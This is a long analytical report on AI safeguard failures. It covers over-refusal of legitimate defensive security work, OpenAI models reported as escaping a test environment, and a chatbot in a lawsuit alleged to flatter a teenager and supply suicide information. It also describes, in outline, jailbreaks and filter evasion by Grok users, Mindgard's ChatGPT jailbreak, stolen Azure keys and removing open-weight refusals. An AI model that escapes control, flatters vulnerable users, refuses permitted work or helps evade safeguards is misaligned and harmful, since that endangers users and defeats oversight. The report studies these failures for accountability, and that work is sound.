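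The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers. They used it to finish an analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and they kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords inside the company. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much but not all of the work.

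The intruder was a group of OpenAI's own models that had escaped from a test environment. According to Talos, OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for the test. Nobody had needed to jailbreak them. The defenders, however, had to work around safeguards designed to stop attackers.

A Cisco Talos newsletter calls this drawback a "safety penalty" and says the refusal delayed Hugging Face's response. It recommends that companies consider running models on private infrastructure or keeping an unrestricted model as a backup. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost. Hugging Face also advises defenders to have their own model ready, but adds that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

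In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defended computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models they tested refused 12.2% overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama 3.3 least often, at 6.6%. The models refused 34.3% of requests for help analysing malicious software and 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure.

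Saying that the work was authorised did not make the models more likely to comply. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Part of the gap could be because students mentioned permission more often when a request sounded dangerous. Campbell and colleagues also rewrote refused prompts to leave out the claim, and the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may come from trying again.

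The absolute figures are also uncertain because the researchers detected refusals by keyword matching and counted vague answers as refusals. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

These results are compatible with the Talos logs, even though claims of permission often worked there. The students' prompts were single messages to older models, whereas the attackers could argue with an assistant for hours, and Talos wrote mostly about attackers who had some success. A model that cannot verify a claim may also accept it from a criminal but treat it as suspicious when it comes from a student. Training models to distrust such claims, as Google did after the false competition entry, could also lead them to refuse more people who really are in a competition.

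Criminals have begun to exploit AI refusals. Calcalist's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it* reports Google's finding that one group added material about biological and nuclear weapons to its malware to make AI security scanners refuse to inspect the code.

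## Sexualised images from Grok and ChatGPT

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began getting sexualised images of real people from the chatbot Grok, often by simply asking, whereas many of the attackers in the Talos logs lied about what they wanted. The X users replied to photographs of women and children with requests to remove the clothing, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Elon Musk's business group includes both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok.

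### Rules, features and defaults

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) quotes a statement in which X said it continued to have "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson also warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

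The companies did not ban all sexual content. xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult material in August 2025. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok's terms of service warn that answers may involve sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or use suggestive language. It was unclear whether putting an adult in a bikini broke a rule until mid-January 2026, when X announced a specific block on pictures of real people in bikinis.

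The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how editing became so easy. From about April 2025, users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter an image. In July, xAI switched to an image model that better preserved the face of the person in the original. Just before Christmas, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, which made the edit.

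The website, the app and the private chat inside X showed the result only to the user, unless they shared a link. But Grok's public account replied in the same thread as the request, and the reply was public by default. Anyone who asked the account for an edit therefore also published it and showed other people how to get one. The companies told the Canadian regulator that they had no process for getting consent from the person in the picture.

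On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The new button cannot directly explain this 14-fold rise, because the count excludes images that users made on the website. The account had been able to edit images for about eight months, so publicity is a better explanation than a new model ability.

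### How many images

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. To reach this estimate, they ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One identified images containing women and the other judged whether images were sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, counted men and children too. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, which comes to about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million Grok images on X. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of more than 23,000 in total.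 Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone puts the 95% range at about 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes about people's ages.

The centre counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear or underwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Its total therefore includes images that may have been legal, and neither estimate could establish who had consented. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, which is a stronger claim than the centre's definition supports.

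News reports at the time put the rate at more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour. That is broadly consistent with the lower of the two estimates, 1.8 million images in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. All these figures could miss a large amount of private use. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes (realistic fake images of people) made on its own app and website.

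Grok gave people a free tool inside a social network they already used, along with an audience for the results. Its capability gain was small in a narrow sense, because other tools could already make such pictures. But the scale of its output was far larger than that of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Videos and still images are not directly comparable.

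### What the restrictions achieved

xAI and X told the Canadian regulator that they learned of the problem and began investigating on 28 December. On the same day, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. X introduced its first major restriction 11 days later, on 8 January, by limiting image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Almost every image in the two main estimates dates from that interval.

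The number of images then fell sharply, according to Conger and colleagues. The restriction is an access control, which can work without any change to the model. However, Futurism (2026) points out that paying users could still have Grok undress people in images, and that Grok's website still let users do this for free.

In mid-January, X said it would no longer let anyone, paying or not, ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. The account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

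In the research group AI Forensics' samples from X, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from more than half (25 December to 1 January) to close to 10% (13 and 14 January). The second sample dates from about the time of the block, so the block alone cannot explain the fall.

Removing existing images was slower. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. After X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct URL.

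Reuters tested Grok in two rounds with requests for sexualised pictures of people. In the second round, Grok produced them for 29 of 43 prompts (67%). The rate had been higher in the first round, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the difference was random. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Grok sometimes complied even when the user said the person had not consented. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined identical or nearly identical requests.

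The test was small, and Reuters did not ask for full nudity. But Reuters sent almost the same requests to each product, so the wording cannot explain why the products responded differently. The test does not show whether the rivals refused because of their safety training or their filters.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on Grok's platform.

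### The regulators' response

In the Canadian investigation, xAI and X argued that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. The regulator disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, run it as a business and used people's photographs to produce the images. In June 2026 it found that both companies had broken privacy law. They had since added several layers of safeguards, but had not shown that these worked well enough, so the regulator left the complaint unresolved.

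Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that the commissioner had recommended suspending the tool until protections were in place. xAI accepted only some of the recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The commissioner used the case to call for privacy laws that include fines and binding orders.

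Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has been investigating X since 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that in February Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction. British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but according to the law firm Katten, it does not cover some chatbots that only let users talk to the chatbot itself. The investigation is therefore about X, even though X's January block did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

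In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also found that accounts without verified ages could sometimes see pornography on X. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding.

By early December, the European Commission had not reached a decision either. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI had little capacity to test the feature or respond when it went wrong.

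A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put AI systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images, for example abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The rule makes providers responsible for the product's design, whereas X's warning in January had threatened users. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

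### Mindgard's report on ChatGPT

*ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, by Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, describes a different way of getting disallowed images. In early May 2026, Mindgard examined a popular prompt for getting uncanny pictures from ChatGPT and found that changing a word or two could make the results much more graphic.

The altered prompt looked harmless and did not ask for violence or sex. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the BBC's story, says GPT-5.4 responded with sexualised images and scenes of severe injury, some of which hinted at sexual crimes. OpenAI's rules prohibit sexual violence and allow erotic content or extreme gore only in limited contexts such as education, art and news.

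Mindgard sent OpenAI a report in May. According to InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026), it received only an automated reply, and OpenAI fixed the problem only after Mindgard went to the BBC. This account seems to come from Mindgard, and an automated reply does not prove that nobody at OpenAI read the report. But if the account is accurate, OpenAI left a known weakness open for weeks until a journalist asked about it.

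OpenAI told the BBC that it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of request. It also said it protects ChatGPT with several layers, including automated moderation and human review. Mindgard replied that it had already found ways around the fix. *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports Mindgard's claim that small changes to the prompt were enough. Mindgard has a commercial interest in showing that built-in safeguards fail, but attackers have also found ways around many other fixes.

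In July, Mindgard told Axios that the prompt also worked on Grok, producing more stylised images of nude women or bloody body parts. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

### Whether these cases were jailbreaks

The two companies told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around Grok's safeguards by using innocent-sounding words. Such requests were jailbreaks, and some users may have needed them to get more explicit images. But many others did not have to evade the safeguards. They openly asked Grok to remove someone's clothes, and Reuters got results even after stating that the person had not consented.

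The definition of a jailbreak in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires a prompt designed to get around safeguards, fits better here than a broad one that counts any request that produces disallowed output. The broad definition would not distinguish a skilled attack from a missing safeguard. By the report's definition, much of what happened on X was disallowed output without an attack. Some of it may not even have been disallowed, since X had no specific block on bikini edits until mid-January, and in those cases the rules were at fault as well as their enforcement.

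The distinction affects how a test would score Grok. On a benchmark like MLCommons's, a model that grants most plain requests scores poorly before anyone attacks it. Its resilience gap could be close to zero, because an attack has few refusals to overcome. A developer who looked only at the gap might conclude that the model was robust.

The ChatGPT case is closer to a normal jailbreak. OpenAI had disallowed the images, and Mindgard deliberately changed the prompt to see whether it could get them. The prompt never mentioned violence or sex, but many jailbreaks don't name the content they are meant to produce. Intent is harder to establish when an ordinary user makes a similar change to a popular joke and gets a horrifying picture by accident, because that user would have typed the same words as an attacker without trying to get around a safeguard.

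An input classifier has little to detect in such a prompt, whoever sends it. A check on the finished image does not depend on the user's wording or intent, so it could catch sexualised images produced by accident as well as those produced by an attack. OpenAI said its new safeguards addressed a type of request. If they mainly look for particular wording, that would explain why Mindgard could get past them with small changes to the prompt.

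Whether the same prompt is a jailbreak can also depend on the product. OpenAI's rules clearly exclude the images that Mindgard obtained from ChatGPT. xAI warns users in its terms to expect some sexual or violent output from Grok, so its rules may allow a nude image of an invented person. But the warning does not fully cover this case, because it applies to people who choose certain features or use suggestive language, and Mindgard's prompt was neither suggestive nor coarse.

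The images also differed in whom they could hurt. A researcher quoted by Malwarebytes said that the woman in one of Mindgard's most disturbing pictures did not exist, but he suspected that the model had drawn on photographs of real victims. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that someone could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of a particular person. Users on X had already made deepfakes of large numbers of real people without the technique, and Grok had published them.

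## Raine v. OpenAI: user circumvention or defective design

xAI and X told the Canadian regulator that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. OpenAI is making a related argument in a California court, in a case about a teenager's death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They say the design of ChatGPT helped cause his death. OpenAI denies this and says he broke its rules, including one against getting around its protections. No court appears to have decided between these accounts, so both remain allegations.

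### The parents' case

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, says that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. It alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt.

The lawyers blame several features of GPT-4o, the model he was using. Its memory, which was on by default, stored personal details and used them in later conversations. The model wrote as if it understood and cared about him, tended to agree with users and flatter them (sycophancy), and often offered to keep talking. The lawyers say he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

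They also say that OpenAI's software detected the danger, but that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. By their count, the software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded his age. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT would, by contrast, refuse a request for the text of a copyrighted book.

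OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post it published on the day of the lawsuit, that human reviewers examined the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. The reviewers could ban the account and, if the threat was imminent, refer the case to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

The flags are the parents' best evidence that OpenAI could have noticed Adam was in danger, but they don't show how well an automatic response would have worked. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so a rule that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 each week would affect more than 900,000 people. The lawyers say the software also missed danger, giving a 0% risk score to a photograph Adam uploaded on the day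 he died that they consider clear evidence of his intention. A check of his whole chat history might have caught the danger.

The last part of the design case is the claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's launch. The parents' lawyers allege that Altman moved the release up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. They say this squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. These allegations rest partly on press reports and statements by former employees. Even if they are true, the parents still have to connect the shorter testing to the failures in Adam's conversations.

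### What OpenAI's rules said about self-harm

The parents put most weight on changes to the published guidelines that describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Edelson PC quotes three versions:

| Date | Instructions on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and do not change or quit the conversation |
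| February 2025 | Do not encourage or enable self-harm, and take extra care; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content |

The lawyers say the first version banned any discussion of suicide and that OpenAI dropped the ban to keep people talking. But the text they quote covers only content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a person who says they feel suicidal is not necessarily asking for such content. OpenAI's August 2025 post says the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If so, the supportive approach began more than a year before the May 2024 guidelines.

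ChatGPT's instruction not to quit the conversation could conflict with its instruction not to enable self-harm, especially when the user keeps returning to the subject. Ending the conversation might not have been safer, since it could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. The complaint cites clinicians who in September 2025 recommended instead that ChatGPT immediately say it is not human and direct the person to someone they trust or a crisis line.

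OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines still prohibited helping someone plan a suicide. The parents therefore allege output that OpenAI had disallowed, even by their own account of the rules. The two sides disagree about why ChatGPT produced it.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's position that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

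The company also says Adam broke its terms of use. According to Gizmodo, it cites rules that forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid anyone to use it for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its safety measures. In a passage Futurism quotes, OpenAI attributes the harm, "in whole or in part", to his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

The 100 referrals are compatible with the parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one answer and give dangerous information in another. The parents' lawyers say ChatGPT often gave no warning, even when Adam Raine first raised a subject.

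Outsiders cannot easily settle this dispute from quotations. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint used selected parts of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December the company added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

If OpenAI is right that Adam deliberately got around its safeguards, some of these exchanges were jailbreaks even under the narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But he was also the person those safeguards should have protected. The threat of an account ban, which may deter a fraudster, does little for someone who is thinking about suicide.

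### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline at first but eventually give an answer that breaks its rules. This can happen without the user deliberately trying to evade the safeguards.

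The post did not explain the cause. One possibility is mismatched generalisation. If safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, a model may not apply it as well after hundreds of messages. Another possibility is that the earlier messages affect the model's replies, because they are part of its input. Park and colleagues found that a short personality description in the system prompt could change whether a model refused, and a long, intimate conversation puts far more text before each request. Neither explanation has been tested on Adam's chats.

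A long conversation can also look safe when each message is judged separately. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that an ordinary request may mean something different after earlier signs of distress. If those signs appeared in another chat, the model may not take them into account.

Sending more messages also increases the risk, as it does when an attacker keeps trying. If each answer had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one failure in 300 answers would be about 26%. The lawyers say Adam sent more than 300 messages on some days. A heavy user could therefore encounter failures that most people never see, even if the safeguards do not weaken. To measure the weakening separately, researchers would have to compare answers to the same request at the end of short and long conversations.

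The published figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which did not make that comparison. According to the parents' lawyers, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in a single-message test but 73.5% in a later test that used conversations. They present the drop as proof that OpenAI had tested the model wrongly. The drop does suggest that the first test missed something, but the second may also have used harder requests, so conversation length may explain only part of the difference.

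The Decoder reports that an update to GPT-5 raised OpenAI's score for suicide-related responses from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. These figures probably measure different things. If they came from the same test and length made the model less safe, the second figure should be lower than the first.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the starting rate. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves seven in ten answers unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one in ten unsafe. OpenAI had also designed these tests to be difficult, so the scores would not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

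Cisco's tests measured a different problem from long conversations with a distressed person. The attackers in those tests adapted to a model's replies, while a distressed person may keep talking for months without trying to bypass the model's safeguards.

### What OpenAI changed

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents influence how ChatGPT responds to their teenager and receive safety notifications about the teenager's use. The same month, OpenAI said it would send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. It also said it was building a system to estimate whether a user was under 18, meant to identify teenagers who have not given their real age.

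The parents' lawyers call the controls superficial because parents have to find them and turn them on, and a teenager can open an account without them. They also object that OpenAI has not restored the refusal rule. Age checks would not have covered most of the people in the related lawsuits. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) cites a court motion that describes eight cases, only two of which involve minors. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if the user might need support.

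The May 2026 changes dealt more directly with long-term use. A separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries partly address the parents' complaint that ChatGPT stored personal details about Adam without recognising the pattern. In OpenAI's tests, they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user as a danger.

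### Foreseeable misuse

The parents are using product liability law, which can make a company pay for harm caused by a dangerous product. According to their lawyers' summary of California's rule, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or "reasonably foreseeable" way, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under this "strict liability", the parents do not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they do for their separate negligence claims.

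Foreseeable use includes some misuse. A chair maker knows that people stand on chairs to reach high shelves, so printing "do not stand" on the seat does not necessarily excuse the maker if the chair collapses as soon as someone stands on it. But the maker would have a much better defence if the owner had sawn through a leg.

OpenAI's rule against bypassing safeguards shows that Adam was not supposed to do what OpenAI says he did, but it also suggests that OpenAI expected some users to try. If a company can foresee a simple way around a protection, the ease of evading it bears on whether the design was good enough. The parents also quote Altman as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach", which makes it harder for OpenAI to call teenagers' reliance on it a surprise.

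This does not make a developer liable for every jailbreak. Attackers have found ways around every system the UK's AI Security Institute has tested, so a standard of perfect resistance would make every chatbot defective. Under the second test, a court can consider whether a safer design was practical and what disadvantages it would have had for users. The parents say OpenAI could have ended the conversations, as it did when users requested copyrighted material. OpenAI could reply that a conversation about suicide needs more judgement than a request for a book.

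It also matters when OpenAI learned of the problem with long conversations. In a blog post published more than four months after Adam's death, OpenAI said it had learned of the problem "over time" but did not say when. The parents say OpenAI knew earlier and kept selling the product without a warning. Internal documents or testimony may settle this better than the blog post.

Even if the design was defective, the parents must show that the defect was a substantial factor in their son's death. OpenAI disputes this, pointing to his earlier suicidal thoughts. California juries can also assign each party a percentage of the fault and reduce the damages accordingly. Park and colleagues' results show how arbitrary those percentages can be when two causes produce the harm only together.

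### Where the litigation stands

Raine is now part of a larger proceeding. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a request in February to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. Coordination lets one judge manage shared questions of fact and law, and is not a finding that the claims are true.

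*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over what they call unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also criticise the company because some of its safeguards are easy to get around. They thus treat circumvention, which OpenAI used as a defence in Raine, as evidence against the company.

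Courts have let similar lawsuits continue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes a case over another teenager's death against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment barred them. In April 2026, OpenAI also failed to stop a federal lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither decision found that a chatbot's design was defective.

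OpenAI is also disputing foreseeability in a Florida lawsuit, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at a university. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

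## Stolen keys and released weights

The dispute in Raine is about what a teenager could get from an ordinary ChatGPT account. In a separate case, Microsoft accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of using other companies' accounts to get around AI safeguards on its Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses build products on OpenAI's models. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft sued the group, ten unidentified people, in Virginia on 19 December 2024.

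### How Storm-2139 worked

A customer's software usually identifies itself to the service with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers. A key works for whoever holds it, and customers sometimes publish theirs by accident, for example in code they share online. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says the company does not know how the group got all the keys. The victims included businesses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

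Microsoft divides the group into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them at various prices, and users who made the images. One tool let users request images from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, through a simple form, without writing code. Another forwarded the requests to Microsoft's service with a stolen key and returned the results. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

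### What the keys and the filter evasion each contributed

Microsoft limits who can use the Azure OpenAI Service and requires customers to give their real name, location and contact details. The stolen keys let the group skip these checks and use the service without paying.

The stolen keys also made bans less effective. Microsoft looks for customers whose requests repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and staff can review the flagged material. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and may suspend its access. When the key is stolen, the email goes to the victim, who might then realize something is wrong. But a suspension shuts out a legitimate business, while the attacker can switch to another key.

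However, a stolen key did not normally turn off the filters. Azure's classifiers check both the prompt and the result for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and the service rewrites image prompts by default to make them safer. Microsoft says the group's software tried to prevent this rewriting and told users when the service had rejected a prompt. It says these features, combined with the stolen access, helped the group work out how to get around the filters.

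Microsoft accuses seven people of using the tools. It says four made forbidden images, while the other three got into the service but do not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Making the images therefore took both access to the service and a way around its filters. A paying customer could have tried the same evasion methods under their own name, so the stolen keys mainly gave the group free use and protection from being identified or banned. Microsoft does not say how many prompts its filters blocked, so we cannot calculate how much the evasion raised the success rate.

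Cancelling a stolen key stops every request that uses it, whatever the prompt. A better filter can also block paying customers who try the same trick. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) reports that Microsoft strengthened its guardrails after discovering the misuse. Microsoft also advises customers to replace their keys regularly or, for finished products, to use its identity service instead. But at the time of the complaint, keys were the default for most Azure services, so customers had to choose the safer option themselves.

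### What the lawsuit achieved

In February 2025, Microsoft named four people it accuses of building or supplying the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the US and abroad.

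The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Neither order decides whether the allegations are true. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* reports that a code repository also went offline.

After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, Microsoft saw people in the group's online channels speculate about who the defendants were. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and some people posted the lawyers' personal information online. Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence that the lawsuit disrupted and deterred the group. The reaction shows that members were worried, but Microsoft gives no figures on whether people made fewer forbidden images.

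The tools were also easy to copy. Microsoft says Krysiak and Tấn each had a version of the forwarding software that worked with several other companies' AI services, and that Yuen had one designed for Google's cloud. Seizing one website would not necessarily stop these versions. Stolen access has remained a problem, as Anthropic's 2026 misuse report shows.

### Which safeguards survive a download

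Storm-2139 needed keys because DALL·E ran on Microsoft's computers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so there is no key to steal or cancel. The table shows what happens to the usual safeguards when a model's weights are released.

| Safeguard | Model hosted by its developer | Copy on a user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer decides who gets access | Anyone with a copy can use it |
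| Classifiers around the model | The developer can run them on every request | They run only if the user installs them |
| Logging and human review | The developer can examine suspicious use | The developer has no record of use |
| Rate limits and bans | The developer can slow or stop a user | The developer cannot enforce them |
| Later repairs | The developer can update the service for everyone | Existing copies stay as they are |
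| Safety training | Present | Present, but the user can undo it |
| Filtered training data | Present | Present, but the user can add what is missing |

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still check accounts and run classifiers, but the developer cannot make every user of the model do the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers this loss of control permanent because people can keep copying and sharing the model after the developer changes its mind.

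Safety training is part of a model's weights, so a downloaded copy includes it. But further training can remove the model's refusals, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse with access to the weights.

Filtering the training data means leaving out dangerous material before the model learns from it. OpenAI, for example, says it removed the most explicit content from DALL·E's training data. Filtering can be harder to undo than a refusal, because the user has to find the missing material and either train the model on it or supply it in documents. It works better for some harms than others. A developer may be able to leave out details about a few dangerous viruses without making the model much less useful. Filtering is harder for computer security, because a model needs much the same knowledge to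 repair software flaws as to exploit them.

### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the safeguards in unmodified versions of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that when CAISI used a jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. The jailbreak prompts were public, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so an attacker would not have needed to write new ones or retrain the model.

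CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so the 94% does not include the effect of any filters on DeepSeek's own website or app. The US models in the evaluation included GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. The gap may therefore reflect how much effort each company put into safety, as well as whether it published its weights.

The US government also had an interest in the result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warns of risks to consumers and national security, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the findings to argue against relying on foreign AI. This interest is a reason to be careful with the political conclusion, but it does not account for a gap as large as 94% to 8%.

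### Newer Chinese models

By July 2026, the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company that CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

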